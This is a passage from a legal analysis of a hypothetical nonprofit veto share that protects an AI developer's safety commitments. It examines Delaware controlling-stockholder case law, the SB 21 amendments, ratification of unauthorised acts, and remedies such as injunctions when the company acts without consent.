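Even complete legal control does not guarantee that the holder will be kept informed. OpenAI's board reportedly learned of ChatGPT's release only after it happened. The Class S nonprofit should receive the results of every required test when management does, and the underlying data if a summary leaves doubts. It should also be able to test models itself before release and question staff without their managers present. It would have to protect this material as carefully as the company does.

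The nonprofit also needs its own experts, since it would otherwise rely on the company's staff to explain the company's requests. Suppose it employs six technical reviewers and two lawyers at $500,000 each a year, including overheads, and spends $2 million a year on outside testing. Its annual budget would be (8 × $500,000) + $2 million = $6 million, the same amount that a two-day delay cost the company in the earlier comparison of vetoes.

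An annual payment would give the company an easy way to punish a refusal. The Ben & Jerry's directors alleged in 2022 that Unilever had refused to pay them, and three years later Unilever cut off the foundation's funding. An endowment would be safer, but to spend $6 million a year at a 4% rate, the nonprofit would need $6 million ÷ 0.04 = $150 million. It should diversify its investments and own no stock in the developer or its competitors, because a stake in a competitor would give it a reason to refuse.

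The sample clause sets short deadlines, so the supporting contract should specify the test results and explanations a complete notice must contain. Otherwise the company could start the deadlines running by sending a two-page summary. The nonprofit would need deputies who could make decisions when members were away, and outside testers who had already agreed to work at short notice.

Nobody should serve on the boards of both the nonprofit and the developer. Most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors did so in November 2025. The nonprofit could also exclude anyone who had worked for the developer or held a large stake in it during the previous three years, and bar its members from taking a job there for three years after leaving. These rules would shrink the pool of qualified people, which is another reason to pay for professional staff.

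Choosing members is harder. If they choose all their own successors, they become the self-appointed guardians that Fried and Reiter criticise, but if the company chooses them, they are unlikely to refuse it anything. The existing members could choose four of the seven members, and universities or scientific academies could choose the other three, much as press associations help select the Reuters trustees. Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, which may discourage them from upsetting anyone with influence over their reappointment. A single six-year term would avoid this, provided only the nonprofit could change it.

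The nonprofit should give written reasons whenever it consents or refuses, and publish a version without dangerous technical details. The company could then see what evidence might change a refusal, and the attorney general and the public could check whether the nonprofit had examined a request before consenting to it.

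## When a veto makes its holder a controlling stockholder

Even a nonprofit with its own money and experts might hesitate to refuse consent if the other stockholders could sue it for refusing. Normally they cannot, because stockholders may vote, or decline to vote, in their own interest and owe no fiduciary duties unless the law treats them as controlling stockholders. *Controlling Stockholder or Member Status under Delaware Law* (Chuff, Cline and colleagues, 2021) is a guide for investors who want to avoid that status.

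Suppose the Class S nonprofit refuses to let the company drop a safety test, a competitor releases its model first, and the company's 100 million common shares fall from $90 to $70. The stockholders have lost $2 billion, far more than the nonprofit's $150 million endowment. If the nonprofit were a controlling stockholder, they could claim that it had breached its duty of loyalty to them and ask a court to make it pay. That duty would also conflict with the nonprofit's own charter, which would require it to put safety first.

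### Control without a majority

Delaware judges traditionally recognised two kinds of controlling stockholder, one that holds more than half of the votes and one that holds fewer but "exercises control over the business affairs of the corporation". Faegre Drinker's *Avoiding Enhanced Scrutiny of Transactions Involving Controlling Stockholders* quotes the second test from *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994).

In *Kahn v. Lynch Communication Systems*, the French company Alcatel owned 43.3% of Lynch, and a supermajority rule in Lynch's charter let it veto mergers. Alcatel blocked an acquisition that Lynch's managers wanted, promoted one involving an Alcatel affiliate, and then offered to buy Lynch. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the finding that Alcatel controlled Lynch, because Lynch's other directors had given way to it.

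In later cases, a veto alone was not enough to make its holder a controlling stockholder. In *Superior Vision v. ReliaStar* (2006), the Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against an insurer that owned about 44% of a company and had used its contractual rights to restrict what the company could do. The court reached a similar result in *Thermopylae Capital Partners, L.P. v. Simbol, Inc.* (2016). Under these decisions, investors could use blocking rights for their own ends without becoming controllers, as long as the board remained free to make its own decisions.

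This rule makes sense because investors bargain for a veto to protect themselves when their interests differ from the company's. If they had to put the company first when using it, the veto would be useless when they most needed it.

The size of a stake never determined by itself whether a stockholder was a controller. Chuff's *Controlling Stockholder or Member Status Under Delaware Law* lists one case in which a 26% holder was not a controller and the company had a larger stockholder. In another, a founder and chief executive was a controller after he refused to work with any rival bidder and caused a committee to reject an offer better than his own.

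Judges came to disagree about how flexible the test should be. According to *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (2025), one group held that some minority stockholders could not plausibly have control and dismissed claims against them early. Another group considered every source of influence, including a job or a contract, and accepted that a smaller stake could be enough. Fewer defendants got out of the case before trial under that approach. Pollman and Will (2025) write that courts sometimes confused a stockholder's control with an executive's influence over the board. They also discuss "transaction-specific control", the idea that a party can control one decision without controlling the company. Someone suing a nonprofit over its veto of a safety policy change would probably make that argument.

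### How Georgetown took over Basho

The main warning for veto holders is *Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC v. Georgetown Basho Investors, LLC* (Laster, 2018), a case about the database company Basho Technologies. Georgetown Basho Investors, an investment fund that Chester Davenport controlled, first invested in Basho in 2011.

In June 2012 Basho sold a new class of preferred stock, Series F. Basho could not issue stock of equal or higher rank without the consent of a majority of that class, which Georgetown owned. This veto was ordinary for a venture investor, and it covered changes "by amendment, merger, consolidation or otherwise". Basho was losing money and needed new investors, who would normally want stock of at least equal rank. Davenport wrote that Georgetown now had "negative control".

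That September the venture firm Updata offered to invest $10 million. Georgetown refused consent in October and offered a loan instead, eventually for up to $7.5 million. The chief executive, who had found Updata, resigned that month.

Under the loan agreement, Basho could draw $1.5 million a month, and Georgetown had to pay within fifteen business days. Georgetown paid the first request on time in May 2013, but took seven weeks to pay the second and almost eight to pay the third. Davenport had told his colleagues that the delays would force the managers to cooperate. Georgetown also made Basho's finance chief justify how the company would spend each instalment. Basho missed its forecasts for two quarters.

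By November Basho was running short of cash. Georgetown proposed a new round of stock, Series G, and demanded an answer within 72 hours. A committee of directors rejected the terms as too one-sided but reversed itself after Davenport threatened to stop the loan. Two weeks later another investor, Southeast Venture Partners, made an offer that Davenport admitted at trial was better.

| | Georgetown's offer, November 2013 | Southeast's offer, November 2013 | Georgetown's final terms, January 2014 |
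|---|---|---|---|
| New money from the bidder | $2.575 million | $12.5 million, plus $10 million if the board needed it | $2.5 million |
| Paid first if Basho was sold | Three times the investment | Twice the investment | Twice the investment, or less after a quick, cheap sale |
| Annual dividend | 8% | 5% | 8% |
| Board seats for Series G | 5 of 7 | 5 of 9, with Southeast choosing two | 4 of 7 |

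The rest of Georgetown's roughly $10 million investment would come from converting the loan into stock. Under the final terms, Georgetown would normally receive the first $20 million from any sale of Basho and share in the remainder.

Davenport told his team to "play along with" Southeast "until time runs out", and for two months he alternated between supporting its offer and attacking it. He also threatened to sue two of Basho's directors personally. Southeast had no committed fund, so it had to persuade its investors to join each deal. Its most important investor, who had serious doubts about working with Davenport, withdrew on 17 January 2014.

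Georgetown sent its final terms at 10:40 that night and gave the board 19 hours and 20 minutes to reply. Basho could not meet its next payroll, according to one director, and the board accepted. The deal closed on 23 January. (The opinion sometimes gives the year as 2013, but its own chronology shows that it was 2014.)

Georgetown now had a majority of the votes and the right to choose most of the board. Davenport expected other investors to join on the same favourable terms, but they took his behaviour as a warning. Basho went into receivership in 2016 and its shares became worthless.

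### What Georgetown had to pay for

The former stockholders first had to prove that Georgetown owed them fiduciary duties in connection with the Series G deal. After they did so, Georgetown and Davenport had to prove that the deal was entirely fair, which they failed to do. Laster ordered them to pay $17,490,650 for the deal. He awarded another $2,778,228 for self-interested actions afterwards, for which a Georgetown employee on Basho's board was also liable, bringing the total to about $20.3 million before interest. The Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the judgment in *Davenport v. Basho Technologies Holdco B, LLC* (2019).

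The veto was only part of Georgetown's power over Basho. Georgetown was also Basho's main lender, held back money it had promised, and misled the directors until its own offer was the only one left. *Delaware Chancery Court Holds Minority Shareholder Liable as Controlling Shareholder* (Mundiya, Seidel and colleagues, 2018) describes the case as one about abusing consent rights, but *Superior Vision* suggests that Georgetown would not have been liable to Basho if it had only refused Updata's money in 2012.

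The same reasoning could apply to other kinds of company. According to the DealLawyers.com post *Controllers* (2020), a Delaware judge later held that veto rights in a limited liability company could, in the right circumstances, give minority owners actual control.

A safety nonprofit has less opportunity to do what Georgetown did, because it has no loan to withhold and no stock that gains from a low price. But paragraph 6(c) of the sample clause gives it some power over financing, because the company needs its consent to pledge model weights to a lender that won't accept the veto. If the nonprofit blocked several such loans and then steered the company to a lender it liked, a judge might well compare its conduct to Georgetown's in Basho.

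### Refusing a change and imposing one

A holder that is already a controlling stockholder still has some freedom to say no. In the Sears Hometown case, decided in January 2024, Laster considered what a controller owes the other stockholders when it votes. Edward Lampert controlled the retailer Sears Hometown and Outlet Stores. A board committee planned to liquidate one of the company's two businesses, and Lampert thought the liquidation would destroy value. He used his votes to change the bylaws to make a liquidation much harder to approve, and removed two of the committee's members.

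Laster reasoned that a controller can generally preserve the status quo for selfish reasons, by refusing to sell its shares or voting against a proposal. When it uses its votes to change the status quo, it must not harm the company or the other stockholders intentionally or through gross negligence. Lampert had changed the bylaws and the board, so this duty applied to him. He met it because he had sincerely and reasonably tried to prevent a loss. He still had to pay damages because Laster found his later purchase of the company unfair to the other stockholders.

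Refusing to loosen a safety policy is on the safer side of this distinction, because the company keeps working under its existing rules. Replacing directors to restore a deleted test is riskier, and Anthropic's Trust would have to do that if its own directors voted for a looser policy. A veto therefore exposes its holder to less legal risk than the power to elect directors, even if both would preserve the same test.

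The distinction can blur in a crisis. If a company's only available funding requires a looser policy, refusing consent leaves the policy unchanged but may bankrupt the company. *Superior Vision* and *Sears Hometown* would both support the nonprofit here, but the stockholders would reply that Georgetown also began by refusing consent.

### The 2025 definition

Delaware's legislature defined the term in March 2025, as part of a bill known as SB 21. Under section 144 of the Delaware Code, nobody is a controlling stockholder without meeting at least one of three tests, counting the shares of affiliates and associates:

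- **Majority vote:** it has most of the votes in general elections for directors, or in elections for directors who together hold most of the board's votes.
- **Board election:** it has a right, "by contract or otherwise", to secure the election of its own choices to a majority of the board.
- **One-third vote:** it has at least a third of the votes described in the first test and authority to manage the business, which together give it as much power as a majority owner.

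Vetoes do not count towards the one-third threshold. An investor with 32% of the votes would fall short even with a long list of consent rights and the chief executive's job, while an investor with 34% and the same job might qualify. The definition would probably have helped Georgetown too. Unless it already had a third of Basho's votes, it would not have been a controlling stockholder while it was forcing the Series G deal through.

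Supporters of a fixed threshold can say that investors need to know in advance whether they owe duties. A fixed threshold also helps judges dismiss weak claims before the expensive stages of a lawsuit. The Basho trial lasted four days and involved 866 joint exhibits and twelve depositions, and a nonprofit spending $6 million a year could hardly afford a similar case. Opponents can object that a fixed threshold lets someone like Davenport stay just below it.

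The legislature also created safe harbours, which are approval procedures that protect deals with controlling stockholders from many legal challenges. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises companies to have such deals approved by an informed committee of disinterested directors, by disinterested minority stockholders, or by both.

On 27 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group*. According to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court upholds constitutionality of SB 21*, the court held that the safe harbours do not unlawfully take away the Court of Chancery's powers, and that the legislature could apply them to claims that arose before the bill passed.

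Neither question was about whether judges can still find control under the older cases. Some professors argue that they can, because the definition only determines who may use the safe harbours. *SB 21, § 144 and Controlling Stockholders* (2025) calls this claim "jaw-dropping". The statute's definitions apply "for purposes of this section", which supports the professors, but a separate rule provides that no person "shall be deemed a controlling stockholder" without meeting those definitions. That rule would be almost pointless if a judge could ignore it, so the professors' critics seem to have the better reading. Until the Supreme Court decides the issue, a careful veto holder should act as if *Basho* were still good law.

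The bill also ended a controlling stockholder's liability for damages when it breaches its duties through carelessness alone. It can still be liable for disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, knowingly breaking the law or taking an improper personal benefit. If a controller made a grossly negligent change like the one Laster described in the Sears Hometown case, a court might therefore order it to undo the change but not to pay damages.

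### The definition applied to four holders

| Holder | Majority vote | Board election | One-third vote | Controlling stockholder? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class S nonprofit | No, it has no vote on directors | No | No | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | Probably, through Class N | Yes, it appoints every director | Not needed | Yes |
| Anthropic's Trust | Yes, it alone elects the Class T directors | Yes, for a majority of the authorised seats | Not needed | Yes |
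| Anthropic's founders' company | Probably, with 50.1% of the general vote | No, the Trust chooses the majority | Probably, because the founders also run the company | Very probably |

The Class S nonprofit fails all three tests by a wide margin. Extending its veto to more safety commitments would not bring it any closer to a third of the votes for directors. But if investors also gave it the right to elect four of the seven directors, it would pass the board-election test. The founders should weigh that extra legal exposure before giving both powers to one holder.

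The OpenAI Foundation's power to appoint the board makes it a controlling stockholder despite its minority stake, so it has to be careful with its other rights. If it used its Class N rights to block new stock and forced the company to raise money from the Foundation on worse terms, the case would closely resemble Basho. Halting a dangerous release is different, because every stockholder bears the cost and the Foundation gains nothing that the others don't. The charter rule that directors must consider only the mission on safety issues should also help the Foundation, though the rule as described applies to directors and doesn't mention stockholders.

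The Trust passes the board-election test even when one of its seats is empty, because it keeps the right to fill that seat. Its lawyers might argue that it does not really control the board if, as Mowshowitz believes, the founders and employees can overrule it, but this argument seems weak because the Trust has its right until they remove it. The Trust's best protection is that its trustees have no financial interest in the company, so there would be little to support a claim of disloyalty.

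The founders' company should now hold the Class F share, which Anthropic planned to issue just before its stock market offering was complete. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the offering had closed. The founders could argue that the share does not pass the majority-vote test because the Trust chooses most of the directors, so the share does not vote "generally" in electing directors. Even if a court agreed, the founders might pass the one-third test, because Dario Amodei is chief executive and Daniela Amodei is president.

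Anthropic probably has two controlling stockholders, and they could disagree about safety. The Class S nonprofit would have a veto over the safety policy without being a controlling stockholder. That would be a considerable advantage because the nonprofit expects to make unpopular decisions.

### How to refuse without taking control

The nonprofit should tie each refusal to a particular commitment in the schedule and explain the danger when it refuses. Its private messages should give the same reasons as its public ones. In the Basho case, Davenport's emails showed what he wanted from his veto, and Laster repeatedly disbelieved his explanations at trial. A well-argued safety memo will not help the nonprofit much if its members also write that they want to teach the chief executive a lesson.

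Forbidding the nonprofit to trade its consent for anything except safety measures also protects it legally. Under section 144, a transaction can fall under the rules for conflicted deals if it gives a controlling stockholder a "financial or other benefit" that the other stockholders do not share. A grant to the nonprofit, a job for one of its members or a donation to a favoured charity could count. The nonprofit is not a controlling stockholder under the statute, but a judge applying the older cases would ask similar questions. If the company wants to drop a test that costs $40 million a year, the nonprofit could still agree to any cheaper test that an independent expert finds equally reliable, but it should not insist on a test from a laboratory it runs.

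When the nonprofit vetoes a proposal, it should also leave the company to choose the alternative. It can explain why a merger would endanger the safety policy, but it should not find another buyer, propose a price or negotiate with the losing bidder. The same applies to loans, senior appointments and computing contracts. Alcatel and Georgetown each blocked a deal and then promoted a deal of their own, which made it much easier to argue that each was running the company.

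Delay can do as much damage as a refusal. Georgetown seldom said no to Southeast, but Southeast ran out of money while waiting for a clear answer. If the AI company needs a decision before a financing closes, the nonprofit should decide within the charter's deadline and keep to its decision unless the facts change.

Finally, the nonprofit should not agree with large stockholders on how it will use its consent. Section 144 treats people who act together under an "agreement, arrangement, or understanding" as a control group if their combined rights meet the definition of a controlling stockholder. Suppose founders with 30 million of the 100 million common shares and a fund with 25 million agree with the nonprofit to oppose a merger and replace the board. The founders and the fund together have 55% of the votes, so the nonprofit could owe the duties of a controlling stockholder even though it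 contributed no votes.

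## Enforcing the veto when the company acts without consent

Even if the Class S nonprofit refuses to let the company drop a safety test, the company can drop it anyway. The nonprofit then has to find out, sue, and get a court order while the order can still make a difference. Delaware judges enforce consent rights, but they can take years and may award very little money.

### What Red Leaf did after a refusal

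Red Leaf Resources, a company trying to extract oil from shale, needed the hedge fund Xerion's consent for thirteen kinds of action, including material changes to its business plan and deals that benefited a director's affiliates. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *PWP Xerion Holdings III LLC v. Red Leaf Resources, Inc.* (2019) describes what happened when Xerion refused consent.

A subsidiary of the oil company Total wanted to leave its joint venture with Red Leaf and agreed to pay $85 million to settle its obligations. One of the subsidiary's officers sat on Red Leaf's board, so Red Leaf's lawyers concluded that the settlement needed Xerion's consent. Red Leaf asked for consent on 31 January 2017, and Xerion declined. The next day Red Leaf's general counsel asked the company's outside lawyers whether it could avoid the requirement. They eventually supplied an opinion, with no reasoning,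 that the settlement complied with the terms of Xerion's stock. The settlement closed on 28 March.

Xerion sued two days later. It could move quickly because Red Leaf had asked for its consent and Xerion had a director on the board. Red Leaf then made information harder to get. In April a committee that excluded Xerion's director chose a new business plan, and its members had instructions to keep it from him. One member advised the others to say they were "just moving forward", not that they had suspended the old project.

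Red Leaf argued in court that its business plan had never changed, because the plan had always been to develop, commercialise and license its technology. Laster replied that this described its business, not its business plan. An AI developer might similarly claim that its policy had always been to build AI responsibly, no matter which tests it had dropped. A detailed schedule of commitments would make that argument hard to win.

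Laster also rejected Red Leaf's argument that its directors had acted in good faith. A board can fulfil its fiduciary duties and still break a contract, and he read the terms of preferred stock as a contract. Xerion's director had voted for the settlement, but Xerion could still refuse consent as a stockholder.

Xerion won on two of its three claims, but the ruling came on 23 October 2019, almost 31 months after Xerion sued. The ruling established only that Red Leaf had broken the consent terms and was still breaking them by following an unapproved plan, and the court left damages for later. By the time of the ruling, Total's subsidiary had been out of the joint venture for two and a half years.

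### Void and voidable acts

The Moelis case showed that waiting too long can defeat a challenge to a voidable act but not to a void one. The company can also ratify a voidable act by approving it afterwards, and a judge can consider what would be fair to everyone involved.

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Staar Surgical Co. v. Waggoner* (1991) shows how harsh the rule on void stock can be. In December 1987 a bank wanted Thomas Waggoner, the chief executive of the medical device maker STAAR, to guarantee the company's debts personally. He agreed in return for preferred stock that he could convert into two million common shares. The directors discussed this in a telephone meeting of about 25 minutes, but they never formally adopted the resolution or the certificate that set out the stock's terms.

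The Court of Chancery let Waggoner keep the common shares as a matter of fairness, but the Supreme Court reversed. The preferred stock was void because the board had skipped steps that the statute required. The common shares came from the preferred stock, so they were void too, and no judge could make them valid.

The nonprofit should check its own share for the same defect. If the Class S board used blank-check authority but never properly adopted the share's terms, the company could answer a lawsuit by arguing that the share did not exist.

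It is less clear how a court would classify a looser safety policy adopted without consent. *Moelis & Co. v. W. Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund* (O'Connell and Lagoumis, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court now asks whether the company had any lawful way to do what it did. The Class S company could have loosened its policy lawfully by getting consent, so the change would probably be only voidable. The nonprofit would therefore have a deadline for suing. Neff and colleagues report that the deadline in the Moelis case was three years.

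### Ratification after a refusal

In 2013 Delaware's legislature responded to decisions like STAAR by adding sections 204 and 205 to its corporation law. Under section 204, a company can ratify an act that lacked a required approval, even if the act was void. The board adopts a resolution that identifies the act, its date and the missing approval. If the act needed a stockholder vote, the company holds one after giving at least 20 days' notice. The law then treats the act as valid from its original date.

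The company could not normally use this procedure to get around the nonprofit. The Delaware Code requires the same class vote for ratification that the charter required for the original act, unless the class no longer has any shares outstanding. If the company eliminated the Class S share, it could then ratify acts it had taken without the nonprofit's consent. The ban on redeeming, converting or cancelling the share also protects against this.

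The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Nguyen v. View, Inc* (2017) sets out the founder's version of a dispute over financing at View, which makes windows that tint electronically. Paul Nguyen, the founder, owned most of View's common stock in September 2009, so View needed his consent for a new round of financing. He gave it as part of a settlement that either side could cancel within seven days. When he read the documents more closely, he found that he would lose his class vote and his board seat. He cancelled on the sixth day, but View had already closed the financing.

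Nguyen took the dispute to arbitration, and View raised about $500 million more while the arbitration continued. In December 2015 the arbitrator ruled that the 2009 financing was void, which also invalidated every later round that depended on it. View's two early investors then converted their preferred stock into common stock, which ended Nguyen's majority, and voted to ratify all the invalidated financings.

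In June 2017 the court refused to dismiss Nguyen's challenge. The judge held that section 204 could cure a failure to get stockholder approval, but could not validate an act that a stockholder had deliberately rejected. He acknowledged that the ruling might be devastating for View, but said View had chosen to keep raising money before the arbitrator ruled.

Nguyen and View later settled, and in February 2018 the court validated all of View's stock, including the shares it had previously said View could not ratify. The ABA Business Law Section's *Proposed Amendments to Section 204 of the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2018) also describes a change to the statute, now in force, under which a deliberate refusal to consent no longer automatically puts an act outside section 204. A judge can still decline to validate the act because someone deliberately withheld consent. Skadden's *Can It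 Be Fixed* (2018) contrasts View with a case in which the court upheld ratifications because the company had no inequitable motive.

A refusal is therefore a strong argument against ratification, but it no longer guarantees that ratification will fail. The nonprofit should put every refusal in writing. Under the sample clause, silence for twenty business days counts as refusal, but the company could later argue that the silence was an oversight a court should cure.

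The nonprofit must also watch for notices of ratification, because it normally has 120 days to ask a court to set a ratification aside as unfair. A listed company can give that notice in a securities filing. Under the Delaware Code's *Proceedings regarding validity of defective corporate acts and stock*, the limit does not apply if the company did not carry out the ratification as section 204 requires, for example because it skipped a required class vote.

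Section 205 lets any director or stockholder ask the court to decide whether a corporate act is valid. As the section is worded, an employee with one common share could challenge the looser policy if the nonprofit did nothing. Someone whose stock may be defective can also apply, so the nonprofit could ask the court to repair a mistake in the creation of its share.

### How a court priced a missing consent

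Fletcher, the investor whose 2011 claim against ION Geophysical failed, won a separate claim over a loan, but the win was worth little. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Fletcher International, Ltd. v. ION Geophysical Corporation* (2013) explains why.

In October 2009 ION was close to bankruptcy. It announced a joint venture with BGP, a Chinese state-owned company, and a $40 million loan to keep it going until the deal closed. As part of the loan, an ION subsidiary issued a $10 million note that the lender could convert into ION stock. ION needed Fletcher's consent before any subsidiary issued a security, but it did not ask for it.

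Fletcher wanted the court to treat the note as ineffective until Fletcher consented to it. The judge thought ION had probably violated the consent right, but he refused an injunction because stopping the deal might have made ION default on its debts, money could compensate Fletcher, and Fletcher had been too slow to act.

Fletcher eventually claimed more than $78 million in damages, nearly twice the size of the loan. Leo Strine, the court's chief judge, calculated the award by imagining the negotiation that would have followed if ION had asked for consent. He assumed Fletcher would have opened with its $78 million demand. ION would have replied that BGP and its banks would never agree, and that it could avoid needing Fletcher's consent by making the note non-convertible. Fletcher would then have settled for a fee. ION's banks had received 0.25% for approving the loan, and Strine assumed Fletcher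 could have got three times that rate. He awarded 0.75% of the $40 million loan, or $300,000, plus interest at a reduced rate.

This method could leave the Class S nonprofit with nothing or a token sum. Its charter would forbid it to sell its consent, so the imagined negotiation would not produce a fee. Suppose the company dropped a test that cost $40 million a year, and the nonprofit would have accepted a $10 million substitute test. The nonprofit could ask for $10 million to pay for the substitute, but the company would reply that damages compensate a claimant for its own losses and that the nonprofit had lost no money. Even if the nonprofit won the $10 million, the company would have saved $30 million in the first year.

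However, having no economic stake should help the nonprofit get an injunction, because it can argue that money cannot replace a safety test. The charter could state that the company agrees, though a judge might not feel bound by that. The nonprofit could still lose to ION's best argument if the company were short of cash and needed the release to survive.

### What a court can still undo

| Act without consent | What a court could order | What would remain |
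|---|---|---|
| The company issues a second Class S share | Cancel the share | Any decisions its owner had already helped to make |
| The board rewrites the safety policy | Declare that the old policy still applies | Gaps where staff had skipped tests |
| The company trains a model without the required safeguards | Stop the training and forbid use of the model | What the staff learned, and any harm during training |
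| The company sells access to a model online | Switch off access | Harm that users had already done with it |
| The company releases a model's weights for download | Stop further downloads | Every copy that people had already made |

A court can also find it harder to undo an act as more people rely on it. Cancelling View's 2009 shares would have been fairly simple in 2009, but by 2017 cancelling them threatened investors who had put in hundreds of millions of dollars. A judge might be similarly reluctant to switch off an AI model that hospitals and businesses had used for two years.

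### Ten days in March

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 the Class S company announces a looser safety policy without warning the nonprofit. The new policy drops a test for biological weapons risks, and the company plans to release a model on Thursday 11 March without running that test.

The nonprofit could ask for a temporary restraining order, which keeps things as they are until a judge can hold a fuller hearing. The table compares a fast response with the intervals in the Fletcher case.

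| Date in 2027 | If the nonprofit acts at once | At the pace of the Fletcher case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | The company announces the new policy | The same |
| 2 March | The nonprofit refuses consent in writing | |
| 3 March | It sues and asks for a temporary order | |
| 9 March | A judge hears both sides | |
| 10 March | The judge rules | |
| 11 March | The company releases the model unless the judge has stopped it | The company releases the model |
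| 3 April | | The nonprofit sues |
| 1 May | | It asks the court to suspend the policy |
| 31 July | | The judge rules, 142 days after the release |

If the nonprofit sued on 3 March but waited for a full ruling on the breach, and the case took as long as Red Leaf's, the ruling would come in September 2029.

The nonprofit could respond quickly, but it would need lawyers with a complaint already drafted, experts who could explain the danger within days, and a judge willing to hear the case that week. The judge in the Fletcher case ruled the day before the deal closed, which suggests that the court will try to meet a real deadline. But if the company announced the policy and released the weights on the same day, the court could not rule in time.

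A judge may also require the nonprofit to put up security in case the order turns out to be wrong. At the earlier figure of $3 million per working day of delay, a two-week order would cost the company $30 million. Security for that amount would equal five years of the nonprofit's budget, so the charter should waive or cap it.

### Remedies to write in advance

When it creates the share, the company could agree to some consequences of a breach. Two of them fit in one additional paragraph of the sample clause.

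> 8. A change, exception or interpretation that lacks the consent required by paragraph 1 has no effect, and the earlier Protected Commitment still applies. If the holder objects in writing and sues within five business days of learning of it, neither the Corporation nor any entity it controls may release a model in reliance on it until the Court of Chancery rules on the holder's request for an injunction.

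The View dispute supports the first sentence. When the arbitrator ruled the 2009 financing void, Nguyen's class vote and an earlier voting agreement came back into force. If the old safety policy also remains in force, each release that ignores it is a new breach, and the company cannot argue that the nonprofit had only one chance to object. But the sentence won't by itself make staff run the old tests, so the nonprofit should be able to tell them directly that the old policy still applies.

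The second sentence creates an automatic standstill, like the one in Belgium's golden shares. It would let the judge start by checking whether the nonprofit had objected and sued on time, which would be quick. Deciding whether a new threshold is looser than the old one may take weeks of expert evidence. The five-day limit also prevents the kind of delay that hurt Fletcher.

A company willing to break paragraph 1 might also break paragraph 8. The nonprofit would still need a judge's order, which directors are much less likely to ignore because they could be held in contempt of court. The nonprofit could also abuse the standstill by objecting to harmless changes, but the company could always release its model by complying with the old policy.

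Neither sentence helps if the nonprofit learns about the change too late. The sample clause already requires notice of every proposed change, and the charter could also require 30 days' notice before the first release that relies on one. But the company could still keep a change secret, as Red Leaf did with its business plan. A partial solution is to require a named officer to certify before each release that the model complies with the commitments the nonprofit last approved. The officer would have a reason to check compliance, because they might have to defend a false certificate in court.

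Extra board seats would be a slower remedy. Britoil's golden share gave the British government control of the board after a takeover, and the Class S share could let the nonprofit appoint directors after a breach. If the nonprofit appointed two of nine directors, it would get information but lose every contested vote seven to two. If it appointed a majority, they could restore the test, but the right to appoint a majority would probably make the nonprofit a controlling stockholder. The company would also dispute whether a breach had occurred, and if the seats depended on a final ruling, the nonprofit might wait as long as Xerion did. The threat of losing seats may deter directors, but it would not stop a release on 11 March.

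The charter could also require the company to notify a regulator or attorney general whenever the nonprofit objects, much as California's attorney general receives notice of certain changes at OpenAI. This would help most if the nonprofit were weak, since a public official could ask why it had not sued. An attorney general's authority over the nonprofit is clearer than any power to stop the company from releasing a model, and the office may have nobody who can assess the danger in ten days. The supporting contract should at least let the nonprofit give officials the test results and its own analysis, despite its promise to keep the company's information confidential.
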